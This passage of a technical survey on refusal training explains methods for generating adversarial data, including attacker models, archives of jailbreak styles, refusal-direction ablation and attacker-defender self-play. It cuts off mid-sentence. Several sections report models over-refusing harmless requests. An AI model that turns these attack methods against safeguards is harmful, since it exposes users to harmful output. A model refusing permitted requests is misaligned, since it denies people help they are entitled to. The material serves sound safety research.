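# Generating adversarial training data for language model refusals

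## Refusal training and the line between requests to answer and to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions. A model that has learned only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read 50 replies that a small model of this kind gave to malicious instructions and found 44 of them unsafe.

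Developers usually keep a model from answering harmful requests through refusal training, which teaches it to decline them while still answering harmless ones. A few hundred examples have a large effect on whether a model declines, but teaching it to decline only harmful requests is harder. Models err most on requests close to the line between harmful and harmless. Ordinary training data contains few of these, so developers generate them.

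### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer pairs a request with a suitable reply and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training changes) to make that reply more probable. One training pair in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* matches an instruction to write a guide to breaking into a house with a polite refusal that mentions the law. Training lowers $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the reply and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$. Training on harmless requests works the same way, with a helpful answer as $y$.

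Each example in preference training contains a request and two replies, one of which is labeled as preferred. The preferred reply is the refusal if the request is harmful and the helpful answer if it is harmless. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other, so each example shows the model a reply to avoid as well as one to give.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with a supervised stage and then a reinforcement learning stage in which the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this for GPT-5. The new reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, each from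 0 to 1. An unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model can do better with a safe partial answer. The researchers give brittleness as their reason for the change. When o3 was given the same technical question about igniting a firework composition in two wordings, it answered the drier one in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 is still meant to refuse outright when no safe reply could help even in part, so it still had to learn which requests to refuse.

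### The two errors

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, an error called over-refusal. Training that reduces one of these errors can easily increase the other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sort requests into four pools by whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it.

People also provoke the first error on purpose. A jailbreak is a wording or addition that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. An attack that obtains harmful answers to 30 of 200 requests has a rate of 15%. The rate depends on the attack, the set of requests, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful.

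Attack success rate is easy to lower if it is the only measure. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero but, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues point out in *XSTest* (2023), would be useless. Developers therefore report both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

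### What "boundary" can mean

Researchers use the word "boundary" for at least three different things: the rule a developer writes, the point at which the model switches from answering to refusing, and a surface that separates the model's internal representations of the requests it answers from those it refuses. These often roughly coincide, and training can target the cases where they differ.

The policy line is the written rule for which requests a model should refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) defines $H$ as the subset of requests on a topic, such as politics, that the developer wants refused, such as requests for targeted manipulation of voters. The policy is a function $T(x)$ that equals 1 when $x$ is in $H$ and 0 otherwise. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different versions of $H$ even if they run on the same model. Developers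 also change their policies. OpenAI used to have its models refuse anything that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues report that the revised policy depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now permissible. Any training example that OpenAI had labelled under the old rule might be mislabelled under the new one.

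A model's behaviour is smoother than any such rule. Ask the same question several times and the model may refuse on some occasions and answer on others, so López-Ávila and colleagues treat refusal as a probability between 0 and 1. The behavioural boundary is the even point, where that probability is about one half. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use a related quantity, the refusal preference margin:

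$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

A positive margin means the model favours refusal, and a margin of zero means it favours neither refusing nor answering. The margin compares one particular refusal with one particular answer, so it only approximates how often the model would refuse in use.

Recent models are still about equally likely to answer or refuse many requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) counted 75 boundary cases, where behaviour varied, for GPT-5.2 and between 32 and 38 for the Claude models in the test. Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, had only 18, which the paper attributes to an extreme bias towards refusal rather than to consistency. Wording also matters, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies rewordings that keep the intent of a harmless request but flip a model from answering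 it to refusing it.

### Inside the model

A language model processes a request as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It then produces a probability for every token that might come next. A refusal is therefore a sequence of tokens like any other reply, and its first few words largely determine the rest.

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is nothing partway between two of them, but a researcher can shift an embedding by any small amount, even to values that don't correspond to any token.

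The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. If $h^{(l)}$ is the list for one token after layer $l$, then $h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$, where $a^{(l)}$ brings in information from other tokens and $m^{(l)}$ is the result of further processing at that token. The numbers in these lists are the activations. Researchers who study refusal usually read them at or just after the end of the user's request. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) treat this as the point where the model's computation determines whether it refuses or complies.

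A language model's activations for a request can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where refused and answered requests differ along a refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed it by subtracting a model's average activations for harmless instructions from its average for harmful ones. Erasing the direction from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

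*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later refinements. One group found families of directions that control refusal, and another separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal itself. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal and found that many of them differed substantially. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 had almost the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. A stronger push therefore makes a model refuse more without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

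The third kind of boundary is based on the direction $v$. Each request gets a score, $s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$, which measures how far its activations reach along $v$. The boundary is the flat surface of points whose score equals a chosen threshold, with mostly harmful requests on one side and mostly harmless ones on the other. Yu and colleagues found that four quite different jailbreak methods all shift harmful requests towards the harmless side. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) chooses training requests that lie near the boundary.

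A model's activations can separate harmful from harmless requests even when the model fails to refuse the harmful ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in languages with abundant training text, such as English and German, and 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, but the harmful requests scored lower, below the range where the model refuses. A developer who looked only at how well the activations separate would miss these failures.

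### Why examples near the line teach more

Röttger and colleagues wrote safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then made the smallest edit that would turn each into a clearly unsafe request. In one pair, the safe question is about killing a Python process (a running program) and the unsafe one is about killing a person.

Suppose a developer trains a model only on obvious cases, such as refusing requests to kill people and answering requests for cake recipes. The rule "refuse whenever the word *kill* appears" and the rule the developer intended both fit this data perfectly, so the data doesn't favour either. If the developer adds the question about killing a Python process, with a helpful answer, the crude rule no longer fits. That question differs from the requests to kill people in what the user wants to kill, so a model that handles both correctly has to respond to that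 difference.

Requests near the line also have a larger effect on the model during training. Suppose the model can only refuse or answer, and gives probability $p$ to the correct option. Under the loss $-\log p$, the gradient with respect to the correct option's logit has size $1 - p$. For a request that the model already handles with $p = 0.99$, the size is 0.01, while at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.5, fifty times as large. Real replies have many tokens, but the same calculation applies to each one. A wrong label near the line produces an equally large gradient in the wrong direction.

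López-Ávila and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with pairs of political requests that share a topic but differ in intent. On pairs held back for testing, the training cut refusals of the harmless request from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful one fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. That is a good trade-off for most purposes. They caution that their training sets were not perfectly matched, so some of the gain may have come from something other than how close the requests were to the line between answering and refusing.

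### An early warning from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*

Bianchi and colleagues had already encountered the problem that near-boundary examples address. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from a collection Anthropic had gathered from people trying to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite the questions as instructions and write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained three small open models on the mixtures.

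Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The paper's headline figure is about 3% of the training data. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test, the smaller LLaMA model scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

But the model with 2,000 safety examples also gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe questions that looked unsafe. The authors suspected that the training data had too few questions of this kind. The experiment was small, with 50 questions and a handful of 2023 models, and the explanation was a guess, but later evidence supports it. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political requests, its average rate of unsafe replies on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, while its refusal rate on the safe questions in XSTest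 rose from 2% to 74%.

Chen and colleagues offer a mechanism. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from the harmful examples, meaning the direction of change in the weights against which training moves. For one harmless look-alike, let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients that would come from training the model to refuse it and to answer it. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples, the look-alike's refusal preference margin changes by approximately

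$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, \langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g \rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far two gradients agree. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful examples' gradients resembled one another closely and agreed more with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$. So each lesson in refusing harmful requests also tends to drag the look-alikes towards refusal. Correctly labelled look-alikes in the data pull the other way, but they have to outweigh a force that the harmful examples exert in concert.

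### The general loop

Methods for producing near-boundary examples differ a great deal in detail, but most fit one cycle:

1. The developer gathers seed requests, existing requests from which to generate new ones.
2. A generator produces candidates. It may be an attacker model, which is a language model that writes requests to make another model fail, or a program that rewrites the seeds. Some methods skip text and alter embeddings or activations directly.
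3. A judge, usually another model or a classifier, decides whether each candidate is harmful and whether the model under attack, the defender model, handled it wrongly.
4. The developer chooses the response to train on: a refusal for a harmful request, a helpful answer for a harmless one, or a partial answer where the policy allows it.
5. The defender model trains on the new examples together with a retain set, ordinary data that keeps it useful.
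6. The generator attacks the updated model. Requests that used to lie near the line may now be easy, and others have taken their place.

Bianchi and colleagues ran a shorter version of this cycle once. They rewrote seed questions, generated safe replies, checked them by hand and trained on the pairs, but they picked the questions at random rather than selecting ones the model got wrong. Adversarial training, an idea from research on image classifiers, repeats the cycle with the worst inputs the generator can currently find.

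## Attacker models that write harmful requests

Developers built their first large collections of attacks by asking people to write them, a practice known as red-teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic, released 38,961 of these attacks. It also found that larger models were harder to attack when they had been trained on human feedback, so people need more attempts to find each new failure. An attacker model can write half a million requests in one run, and a judge can score the reply to each one.

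In the simplest arrangement, the defender stays fixed while the attacker searches for requests that make it fail. The developer collects these requests and then trains the defender on them. Most papers on attacker models stop before the training step, so there is much more evidence that attacker models find failures than that training on those failures helps.

### Four ways to get attacks from a language model

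This line of work began at DeepMind with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. The failures were mostly insults and crude remarks rather than help with crimes, but the set-up works with any judge.

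The researchers first used plain sampling. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list, which produced 500,000 different questions. They had not asked for provocative questions, but 18,444 of the questions (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

The second method, few-shot prompting, put five of those questions into the list as examples before Gopher continued it. The researchers picked each example with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the judge's score for the reply to that question. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0.1. The new questions succeeded more often than the sampled ones and were about as varied. The third method fine-tuned Gopher on the successful questions. It did about as well as few-shot prompting, but its questions were less varied.

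The fourth method, reinforcement learning, started from the fine-tuned attacker and rewarded it for each offensive reply it drew from the chatbot. At the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions drew one. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

A milder setting produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries. The machine-written questions were also less often offensive themselves, at most 19% of the time for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for plain sampling, compared with 36% for the human-written ones. This helps developers looking for near-boundary examples, since openly abusive questions are easy to recognise.

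Perez and colleagues suggested fixes, such as deleting a joke that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, but they did not train a defender on the attacker's questions.

### Why the attacker repeats itself

Most later attackers train on some version of this reward:

$$R(x) = H(x, y) + \lambda N(x) - \beta U(x)$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's request and $y$ is the defender's reply. $H$ is the judge's harm score from 0 to 1, $N$ is a bonus for novelty, and $U$ is a penalty for unnatural text. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much $N$ and $U$ count. The usual penalty is $U(x) = \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$, which compares the request's probability under the trained attacker, $\pi$, with its probability under the language model the attacker started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Nonsense is very unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so an attacker that writes it gets a large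 penalty.

Suppose only three requests work against some defender, with harm scores of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, and leave out the bonus and the penalty. An attacker that writes each request a third of the time averages 0.8, and one that always writes A averages 0.9. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards always writing A, and the developer ends up with 10,000 successful attacks that are all the same request and amount to one training example.

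The penalty for unnatural text slows this collapse, at a price. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the distribution that maximises the harm score minus the penalty:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{H(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the untrained attacker writes A, B and C 1% of the time each, and the other 97% of its requests score zero. With a heavy penalty, $\beta = 1$, about 94% of the best attacker's requests still score zero. With a light penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A 66% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, which looks like a good compromise. Real training often fails to reach this mix, because the attacker learns only from requests it writes, and once A dominates, it seldom writes B.

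Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several values of $\beta$ in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Higher values gave more variety but less success, and no value matched a novelty bonus on both measures.

If the bonus adds 0.5 to the reward for any request unlike earlier ones, and shrinks to zero as the attacker repeats the request, then A's reward starts at 1.4 and falls to 0.9. By then B would earn 1.3 and C would earn 1.2, so training favours switching. A bonus of 1.0 would be too large, because a new request that provoked nothing would earn 1.0, more than the 0.9 for a repeated A. Hong and colleagues name this need for tuning as a limitation of their method.

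### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues give the attacker two bonuses for novelty, both measured against everything it has written so far in training. The first falls as a request shares more runs of words with earlier requests. The second falls as the request gets closer in meaning to earlier ones, measured with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They also reward the attacker for being less predictable and, when the defender is a chat model, penalise text that a separate classifier labels as gibberish.

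The comparison with past requests accounted for most of the increase in variety. Rewarding unpredictability alone raised one measure of variety slightly and the other not at all, since an attacker can choose unpredictably among a handful of old requests. An earlier method that rewarded varied replies from the defender also performed poorly, because the attacker could keep asking nearly the same question as long as the answers differed.

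The attacker trained with both novelty bonuses succeeded at least as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it wrote more varied requests. Although it was only a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, it found 196 requests that drew replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat that the judge classified as toxic.

Some of those 196 are doubtful. One asked what a child can do for a parent. The model answered that children cannot provide support of any kind, which is silly but hardly toxic, and the judge gave it an 85% probability of toxicity. Such errors matter more in training than in testing, because a developer who paired that question with a refusal would teach the model to refuse harmless questions.

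### Keeping an archive

A developer can also fix the kinds of variety in advance. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, keep an archive in the form of a grid, with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best request found so far for its combination. The search repeats three steps:

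1. The program picks a request from the archive at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current requests are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the request twice, first to fit the new category and then to fit the new style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The defender answers the new request. A judge compares that answer with the defender's answer to the cell's current request, and the request that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

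The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one because, once a request reaches the maximum score, a better request can't score higher. The judge also votes several times, swapping the order of the answers between votes, since language models can favour whichever comes first.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the requests in the archive succeeded. The search did worse when it rewrote requests only within their own cells, since a trick that works for one crime often needs only a small change to work for another. It also did worse when it wrote each request from scratch.

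Removing the similarity check in the second step raised success from 92% to 99% but made the requests less varied. The overlap in their wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search copied its best requests into many cells.

Requests that succeed against one model may fail against another. Archives built against Llama 2-chat succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, a less cautious open model, but archives built against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. A developer who wants near-boundary examples for a well-defended model probably has to search for them against that model or one at least as hard to attack.

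### Choosing the goal before the wording

Someone still has to choose the grid's categories and styles. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that leaves more of that work to a language model. The method first generates varied goals, then trains an attacker to achieve them.

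The goals came from 5,000 human-written attacks. For each attack, a language model wrote down the writer's goal and a criterion for success. For example, the goal might be to get an explanation of how to embezzle money, and the criterion would be whether the reply explains this in detail. Most of these attacks fail against a modern model, but at this stage they only need to be varied.

The attacker then trains on one goal at a time, and its reward is a product:

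$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{different}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The first factor averages two scores, one for meeting the goal's own criterion and one from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The second rewards closeness to an example request for the goal. The third rewards difference from the attacker's earlier attempts. The last penalises length, because the attacker had learned to look original by padding its requests with arbitrary text.

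Multiplying the scores penalizes a low score on any one aim more than averaging does. An attack that scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for difference averages 0.55, close to the 0.6 of an attack that scores 0.6 on both, but their products are 0.1 and 0.36.

The earlier attempts come from multi-step training, in which the attacker writes five requests in a row for the same goal and sees which of the previous ones worked. Two requests for the same goal will share subject matter whatever their tactics, so the researchers remove from each sentence embedding the part that lies along the directions in which goals differ. What remains mostly reflects style, and they compute

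$$R_{\text{different}} = 1 - \max_{t<T} \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

where $p_T$ is the latest request, $p_t$ an earlier one, $\phi_{\text{style}}$ the remaining part of the embedding, and sim the similarity of two embeddings. The nearest earlier attempt sets the reward, so the attacker cannot alternate between two favourites.

They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with refusal training. Higher variety scores mean more varied requests.

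| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on the moderation score | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same with Hong and colleagues' novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
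| With separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The goals and repeated attempts restore much of the variety that ordinary reinforcement learning removes, but they modestly lower the success rate. The novelty-bonus row is weak evidence because its success rate had a spread of 42 percentage points across three runs.

The success rates in the table come from the moderation classifier, which flags harmful text of any kind. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the criterion for the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt attacker and 3% for the multi-attempt ones. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier regardless of the goal. The first half of the method produced 5,000 varied goals, but the successful requests lacked much of that variety. Beutel and colleagues recommend combining such attackers with defender training,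 but they did not train a defender themselves.

### Unseen goals and trillions of combinations

Two papers from April 2026 extend these ideas in different directions. In the NVIDIA paper *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could pursue a goal it had never trained on, given only a description. Such an attacker would help a developer whose policy has just changed, or who is worried about something ordinary safety classifiers miss, such as code that leaks private data.

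A large language model uses each description to write specific instances of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives one instance and one disguise and writes a request. Its reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output too malformed to use.

The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on goals from training and from 20.9% to 29.4% on unseen goals. An attacker trained against a different defender reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. The results for training goals and unseen goals are not directly comparable, because a language model graded the former and simple programs checked the latter. Success was zero on some unseen goals because the generated instructions had drifted from what the program checked. Even so, the gain on unseen goals was much smaller, and success on some of them peaked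 after the first pass through the training data, a sign that the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

Reinforcement learning again failed to increase variety. The untrained model's successful requests were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. Adding a reward for variety improved both variety and success on unseen goals in one configuration but made training collapse in another. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers leave training a defender to future work.

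In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the American bank Capital One keep the attacker's weights fixed and learn which instructions to give it. They start from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers had collected and combined at random. Combining one request with two tactics already gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions.

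Zymet and colleagues use a bandit, an algorithm that learns which options work best as it chooses among them. In each trial, it samples 500 random combinations and estimates each one's chance of a successful attack, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then draws a random score from each estimate and picks the combination with the highest score, so it sometimes chooses an untested combination over a proven one. The attacker writes the request, the defender answers, and the judge's verdict updates the estimates. The bandit is a tiny network with about 2,200 weights. It can generalise because its inputs are sentence embeddings, which place similar requests near each other.

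One setting controls how strongly the bandit favours exploration. These are the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B:

| Choice of combinations | Successful attacks | Different seed requests among them | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

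With less exploration, the bandit found five times as many successes as random choice but used each successful seed request about four times. With more exploration, it found fewer successes but from more seeds, and the attacks were almost as varied as random ones. Random choice wastes so many trials on hopeless combinations that a modest amount of learning improves success with almost no loss of variety. The exploratory setting seems better for training data, although Zymet and colleagues did not train a defender to check.

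### Evidence from trained defenders

Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse harmful requests generated against it. They built 15 archives, containing 1,500 requests in all, and used 12 archives for training and three for testing. The larger Llama 2-chat 70B wrote the refusals. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate on the 300 test requests from 92% to 0.3%. It also reduced the success rate of a different automated attack from 14% to zero, so the benefit was not limited to requests from the program that generated the training data.

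They then ran the whole search again on the trained model, and this new search reached 39%. The held-out requests had come from searches against the old model, so they targeted weaknesses that the training had just repaired, while the new search could find others. Both figures show improvement, but 39% is the better guide to what a determined attacker would find.

Yun and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of attackers as sources of training data. They took four small open models, trained a separate copy of each on the output of each attack method, and then exposed the copies to attacks from the various methods. These are the average shares of attacks that the defenders resisted:

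| Source of the training requests | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.6% |
| Few-shot prompting | 52.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on harm | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with periodic defender updates | 99.7% |

Attackers with more training generally produced better data. But adding the novelty bonus to ordinary reinforcement learning gained only 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Hong and colleagues had shown that the bonus makes requests more varied, but here that variety hardly helped the defender. This suggests that a score for how varied the text is is a poor measure of its value as training data. The evidence is one comparison on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that novelty bonuses are useless.

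A GFlowNet attacker learns to write each request with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{H(x)/\beta}$, the target distribution given earlier. Its loss is the squared difference between the log-probability it gives a request and the target log-probability. In the example with A, B and C, an attacker that always wrote A would incur a loss for giving B and C too little probability. A GFlowNet attacker can also learn from stored requests, so it can return to B after a long run of A. Even this attacker tended to settle on easy targets. The published samples from one such attacker are all rewordings of a request to find someone's home address.

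None of these percentages measures over-refusal. The attackers are rewarded for eliciting harmful replies, so the collections contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a gap that also made Bianchi and colleagues' model overcautious. Samvelyan and colleagues report that a helpfulness score fell only from 0.518 to 0.513, and that scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But those tests use mostly ordinary requests, so they would miss most over-refusal.

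The last row of the table comes from Yun and colleagues' own method, which updates the defender during the attacker's training. At regular intervals, they train the defender to refuse everything the attacker has found so far, then reset the attacker to its untrained state and let it search again. Requests for home addresses stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find something else. At the end, they train the final defender on the requests from every round. Attacks from this method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on ordinary GFlowNet data, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on this method's data. The updates added about 6% to the training time. Self-play goes further and trains the attacker and the defender at the same time.

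## Training the attacker and the defender together

A defender learns little from requests it already refuses reliably, so a fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as training continues. Finding the defender's remaining weaknesses requires new attacks against the updated model.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, trained an attacker and a defender for three rounds, kept every version of both, and ran each attacker against each defender. These are the shares of attacks that drew a harmful reply:

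| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.89% | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| After round 1 | 88.21% | 59.02% | 14.55% | 7.08% |
| After round 2 | 91.28% | 90.55% | 51.47% | 24.92% |
| After round 3 | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | 73.97% |

The original attacker succeeded against the newest defender 3.12% of the time, and the newest attacker succeeded 73.97% of the time. A developer who kept testing with the original attacker would therefore think the problem nearly solved. The defender became much harder for older attackers to break, but attackers from its own round succeeded more than half the time, with rates of 55%, 59%, 51% and then 74%.

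### Taking turns

The alternating method goes back to Meta, where Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, built both models from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They wrote about 2,400 harmful requests by hand and used 1,700 of them for training. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker received requests that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The defender answered them. Two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, scored each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
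3. Requests that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, each paired with the older request that had inspired it.
4. Answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became training examples for the defender.

The helpfulness score kept many bare refusals out of the training data. When the defender flatly declined to write a tweet calling someone a drug user, its reply scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, and the program discarded it. Another reply, to a question about avoiding taxes, warned that evasion is illegal and listed legal ways to save. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness and went into the training set.

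After four rounds, unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7% as scored by the reward model and by 53.7% as judged by human raters. Ge and colleagues had also used the reward model to select the training data, which may explain part of the gap. Helpfulness on ordinary requests stayed stable. By the last round the defender had almost stopped changing, and the researchers had to sample several answers to each request to collect enough new training data.

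MART trains the defender only on good answers, while Diao and colleagues also used bad ones. In each round, their attacker wrote five requests from each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the defender answered each request five times. A safety classifier then judged the 125,000 replies. The researchers trained the attacker to prefer a request that had worked over one from the same seed that had failed, and the defender to prefer a safe reply over an unsafe reply to the same request. The defender's pairs exist only for requests that it answered both safely and unsafely, so the method automatically selects near-boundary examples.

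The defender, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without earlier safety training, gave harmful replies to 62.2% of a fixed set of test requests at the start, 10.95% after two rounds and 7% after three. With a version of MART, the rate was 32.85% after two rounds. The newest attacker still broke the three-round defender 73.97% of the time.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe this contest as a two-player game. The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a request $x$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y$, and a judge gives a reward $r(x, y)$. An unsafe reply gets −1, a bare refusal gets 0, and a safe and useful reply can get up to 1. The defender tries to raise the reward and the attacker tries to lower it:

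$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The game is zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. It is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender replies safely to every request.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the attacker and defender are at equilibrium and the defender gives an unsafe reply to some request. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward, so the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so the two are not at equilibrium.

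This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so the theorem doesn't cover harmful replies that the judge misses. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same request, whereas language models usually sample their replies. Suppose a model answers some request harmfully one time in ten, for a reward of −1, and otherwise gives a safe reply with a reward of 0.5. Its average reward is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.35$, which is higher than the reward for refusing. If the attacker can already keep the defender's reward below 0.35 with other requests, it gains nothing by sending this one, so the flaw can remain at equilibrium.

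A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem. If the attacker sends only requests for which refusal is the best reply, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the game is at equilibrium even though the defender is useless.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Take a very simple zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses a number $a$, the defender chooses a number $d$, and the defender's reward is $ad$. The equilibrium is $a = d = 0$. If both sides repeatedly take small steps of size $\eta$ in the direction that helps them, then

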